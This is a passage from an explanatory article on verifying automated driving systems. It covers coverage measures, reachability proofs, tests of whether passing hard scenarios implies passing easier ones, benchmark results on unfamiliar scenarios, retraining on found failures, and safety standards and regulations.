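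L also has to come from knowledge of the vehicle, because tests can only give a lower bound on it. For the vehicle with two braking levels, the margin jumps by 4.67 metres at a gap of 14 metres, so no value of L is large enough, yet runs at gaps of 12, 26 and 40 metres suggest that the margin changes by no more than a metre per metre. Any threshold in the driving software can cause such a jump.

Without a value for L, testers can still measure how well their runs fill the scenario space. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, *dispersion*, which is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. Dispersion is hard to compute with many parameters, so some researchers use an average instead. They lay a reference grid over the space and measure the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, capping each distance at the grid spacing. They then divide the average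 distance by the spacing and subtract the result from one to get the coverage.

Coverage can be high even when the tests miss every failure. Suppose a vehicle fails only at gaps from 14 to 16 metres. If the tester runs a reference grid of 29 gaps, from 12 to 40 metres, but skips 14, 15 and 16, all 26 runs pass and coverage is 1 − 3/29, or about 90%.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the space, so 0 means perfectly even. If a guided search puts 90% of its runs into a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.8. A search that concentrates on low margins will therefore usually score badly on coverage, and a tester who also wants good coverage needs to set aside separate runs to fill the gaps.

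### Proof by reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* considers all permitted starting conditions together instead of simulating single runs. The analyst computes a set that contains every state the vehicles could reach from those conditions. If no state in the set breaks the constraint, no scenario in the model can break it.

Suppose the starting gap is between 12 and 40 metres, the closing speed is at most 8 m/s, and the ego vehicle reacts within half a second, then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The gap can shrink by at most 4 + 5.33 = 9.33 metres, so the margin is never below 0.67 metres. This calculation covers every combination of values in those ranges.

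It is wrong for the vehicle with two braking levels, which sometimes brakes at only 3.2 m/s². If the analyst widens the range to include gentle braking, the gap can shrink by 14 metres, and the analysis reports a possible collision at a starting gap of 12 metres. This is a false alarm because the vehicle brakes hard at that distance. To remove it, the analyst has to include the rule that links braking to the gap.

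In a real driving system, such rules may be spread across a large program or a neural network. Corso and colleagues say that analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Li and colleagues say that reachability methods often rely on simplifications that can make the results less accurate.

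| Method | What it establishes if no run fails or the proof succeeds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Guided search | The scenarios it tried passed | The simulator is right about those scenarios |
| 3,000 random runs | The failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | The runs are independent and match real traffic |
| Grid of tests | No margin in the scenario space is below a calculated limit | The tester knows how quickly the margin can change |
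| Reachability analysis | No permitted scenario breaks the constraint | The model includes everything the vehicles can do |

### Does passing a hard test cover the easier ones?

A vehicle that passes the most difficult scenarios may still fail easier ones that the search didn't test. Li and colleagues say that most test methods assume passing the harder scenarios implies passing the easier ones, but that current driving systems often don't satisfy this assumption. They call a driving system *rational* if passing a test implies passing every less critical one. On the same road layout, one test is less critical than another if every safe way of driving in the harder test is also safe in the easier one.

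Their tests use situations simple enough that one can calculate the hardest case that still has a safe way through. The ego vehicle approaches a point where it must give way to a car arriving at the speed limit, and another car stands still on the far side. The ego vehicle can wait, or it can go first if it has time to cross and room to stop behind the stationary car. Suppose the speed limit is 15 m/s and the ego vehicle is 10 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 5 m/s, accelerating at 2.5 m/s² and able to brake at 5 m/s². It reaches the point after 1.46 seconds at 8.7 m/s and then needs 7.5 metres to stop. Going first is therefore safe if the arriving car is at least 22 metres from the point and the stationary car is at least 7.5 metres beyond it, and moving either car further away makes the test easier.

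The researchers tested eight open driving systems on merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. Five of them, Apollo and all four systems that use a neural network for the whole driving task, passed a test and then failed a less critical one. Where such failures occurred, they made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of the test cases. The researchers found none in the other three systems, but that doesn't prove that those systems are rational. The vehicle with two braking levels is irrational in the same sense, because it passes at a gap of 12 metres and fails at 14.

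Changes that seem irrelevant can also alter what a system does. LMDrive, one of the neural networks, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merging point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Two scenarios that look equivalent to a tester may therefore need separate tests.

Li and colleagues also looked for *determinacy*. If a determinate vehicle completes a manoeuvre safely, it will also do so when the test starts from any point along the way. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking, so a safe run doesn't establish that every point along it is a safe place to start. For example, CARLA's built-in autopilot crossed an intersection safely after starting 11.05 metres from the crossing point at 5 m/s. After 2.7 metres it was travelling at 6.3 m/s. When the researchers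 started a new test from that position and speed, with the arriving car where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated less and hit the other car.

A vehicle can also pass a test by luck. In one of the paper's examples, two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, an ego vehicle that ignores the other car will pass 81% of the tests. Li and colleagues therefore count a pass only if the vehicle had to change its speed to avoid failing. They are equally critical of tests that no vehicle could pass, and cite an analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents generated by AV-Fuzzer to other vehicles.

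The researchers conclude that testing can't currently provide strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design driving systems to be rational and determinate, so that a few tests near the limit could stand for many easier ones. The test results support the criticism well, since a single counterexample can show that a system is irrational. The remedy is less certain, because the calculations cover a single conflict with one arriving car, and the researchers themselves find it hard to imagine how a developer could guarantee rationality in a neural network that does all the driving.

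### What the scenario space leaves out

A search can't find a failure that depends on something outside its scenario space. If the parameters are only the positions and speeds of cars, the search will never replace a pedestrian with a deer. The simulator also limits the search. According to Li and colleagues, CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a test that picks routes at random will rarely include one.

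*Fail2Drive*, the benchmark with paired routes, measures how much this can matter. Its 100 ordinary routes use standard CARLA scenarios, which are familiar to the driving systems from training. Its 100 altered routes introduce 17 new types of scenario, such as animals crossing the road, obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and completely blocked roads. The table gives the share of routes each system completed successfully.

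| Driving system | Familiar scenarios | Unfamiliar scenarios | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

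The success rate of the seven learned systems fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The rule-based expert shows that nearly all the routes have a solution. It receives exact information from the simulator, and the researchers extended it to handle the new scenarios. PlanT 2.0 also receives the exact positions of objects, but it fell from first to second among the learned systems.

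Some of the failures came from small changes. PlanT 2.0 scored perfectly at one type of construction site but scored zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. In another scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best learned systems all scored zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to objects directly. A search that varied only the position of the construction site or the speed of the traffic could have run for years without finding either problem.

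On a score that combines route success with driving quality, the four best systems lost an average of 54% in scenarios that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, but only 7% in scenarios where they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. A tester can use such results to decide what to add to a scenario space, but *Fail2Drive* acknowledges that testing can never fully settle the problem of rare situations. Its rules also forbid developers to train on its scenarios, because the scenarios would then become familiar.

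### Training on the failures

Developers naturally want to use the failures they find. For a neural network, that can mean adding them to the training data, as Biagiola and Tonella did with GenBo. They tested Dave-2, a network that steers from camera images, on a track where it had driven two laps without leaving its lane. GenBo looks for two almost identical starting states, one from which the car stays in its lane and one from which it doesn't. It works as follows:

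1. It picks a position, heading and speed from a normal lap, makes a slightly altered copy, and checks that the car succeeds from both.
2. It makes the pair harder in several small steps, by moving the car off centre, turning it away from the direction of the road or raising its speed.
3. It uses a binary search to find the step at which one state of the pair succeeds and the other fails.

In one pair of tests, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left the lane when it started at about 27 km/h. GenBo found an average of 5.9 such pairs per search for the best version of the network, although ordinary laps on the same track had shown no failure.

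The researchers then placed an autopilot in each failing state and recorded how it steered. They added these recordings to the original training data and retrained the network from scratch. On eight other tracks, the best version's average success rate rose from 18.75% to 32.5%. The success rate rose from 23% to 78% on one track and from 70% to 93% on another, but stayed at zero on three.

Training on failures can also make a network worse. When the researchers used failures found by the simpler program, the average success rate hardly changed, at 19.5%. Success rose from zero to 41% on one track but fell from 56% to almost zero on another. Every version still completed the original training track every time, so results on that track did not reveal the drop.

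After a network is retrained on the failures a search found, the same search is no longer an independent test. It will probably find fewer failures even if the network is no better in other scenarios. The same applies to software that engineers repair by hand. Suppose a vehicle fails in one scenario in 500, and the search can reach only half of those failures. The developers repair that half, and the next search finds nothing, although the vehicle still fails in one scenario in 1,000. Testing the vehicle in 3,000 new random scenarios would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure.

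The random scenarios have to be new each time. If the developers repair the failures and rerun the same 3,000 scenarios, finding no failures shows that the repairs worked, but it no longer puts an upper bound on the failure rate. Biagiola and Tonella avoided this problem by measuring the improvement on separate tracks. Developers can also avoid it by having another team keep some scenario types hidden from them, or by using a different search method for the final check.

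### The search in a safety case

In a safety case, every piece of evidence has to support a specific claim. A search that finds no failure could support the claim that, for a given version of the software, the lowest margin in 2,000 simulated cut-ins with gaps from 12 to 40 metres was 0.67 metres. To claim that the vehicle handles cut-ins safely, the manufacturer also needs evidence about the simulator, the chosen ranges and the search's ability to find faults.

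Three voluntary standards describe how to combine such evidence. ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It distinguishes scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Finding a failure turns an unknown hazard into a known one, which the developers can then remove. A search that finds no failure doesn't show how many unknown hazards remain, so the standard also requires an analysis of the system's weaknesses, tests of known hazards, validation against unknown ones and monitoring after release.

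ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets out how to evaluate automated driving with scenarios, but only on motorways and similar roads. Evaluators derive critical scenarios from problems with perception, traffic and vehicle control, then judge whether they are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A search can find the difficult combinations of values within each type of scenario. The manufacturer still needs traffic data to show which values are foreseeable, and a reference driver to show which crashes are preventable.

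UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. The manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, have the argument independently assessed, and track after release whether its assumptions hold. The standard doesn't require a set number of miles or simulations. Li and colleagues describe UL 4600 and the earlier version of ISO 21448 as frameworks for making the whole safety assessment more valid, which includes analysing how parts of the system could fail.

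Legal requirements differ by country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal government doesn't approve driving software before sale. Since 2021 the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and some states, including California, require permits. A search that finds no failure therefore mainly helps the company there decide whether to release the vehicle.

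The European Union requires approval before fully automated vehicles can be sold. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the authorities assess the manufacturer's safety documentation, audit its safety management and test the vehicle. Manufacturers must also report on safety once the vehicles are in use. Simulation can supply part of the evidence for approval if the manufacturer shows that the tools are credible.

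The UN regulation of June 2026 exists in two identical versions under separate agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's territory without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The vote alone doesn't change US law, because each country still has to adopt the rules through its own procedures.

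Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. The Korea Herald quotes a UN official who expects January 2027, while the Emirates News Agency (WAM) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. January is more plausible for the version under the 1958 agreement, because countries have six months to object under that agreement. So in late 2026 the regulation has been adopted, but manufacturers probably can't get approvals under it yet.

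The regulation requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, which is broader than the driver models for specific conflicts in UN Regulation 157. Besides credible simulation, manufacturers must provide track tests, real-world trials and an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must also record safety data and monitor the vehicles continuously after release. Road trials and monitoring can reveal unforeseen situations missing from the scenario space, and testers can then add them to the next search.
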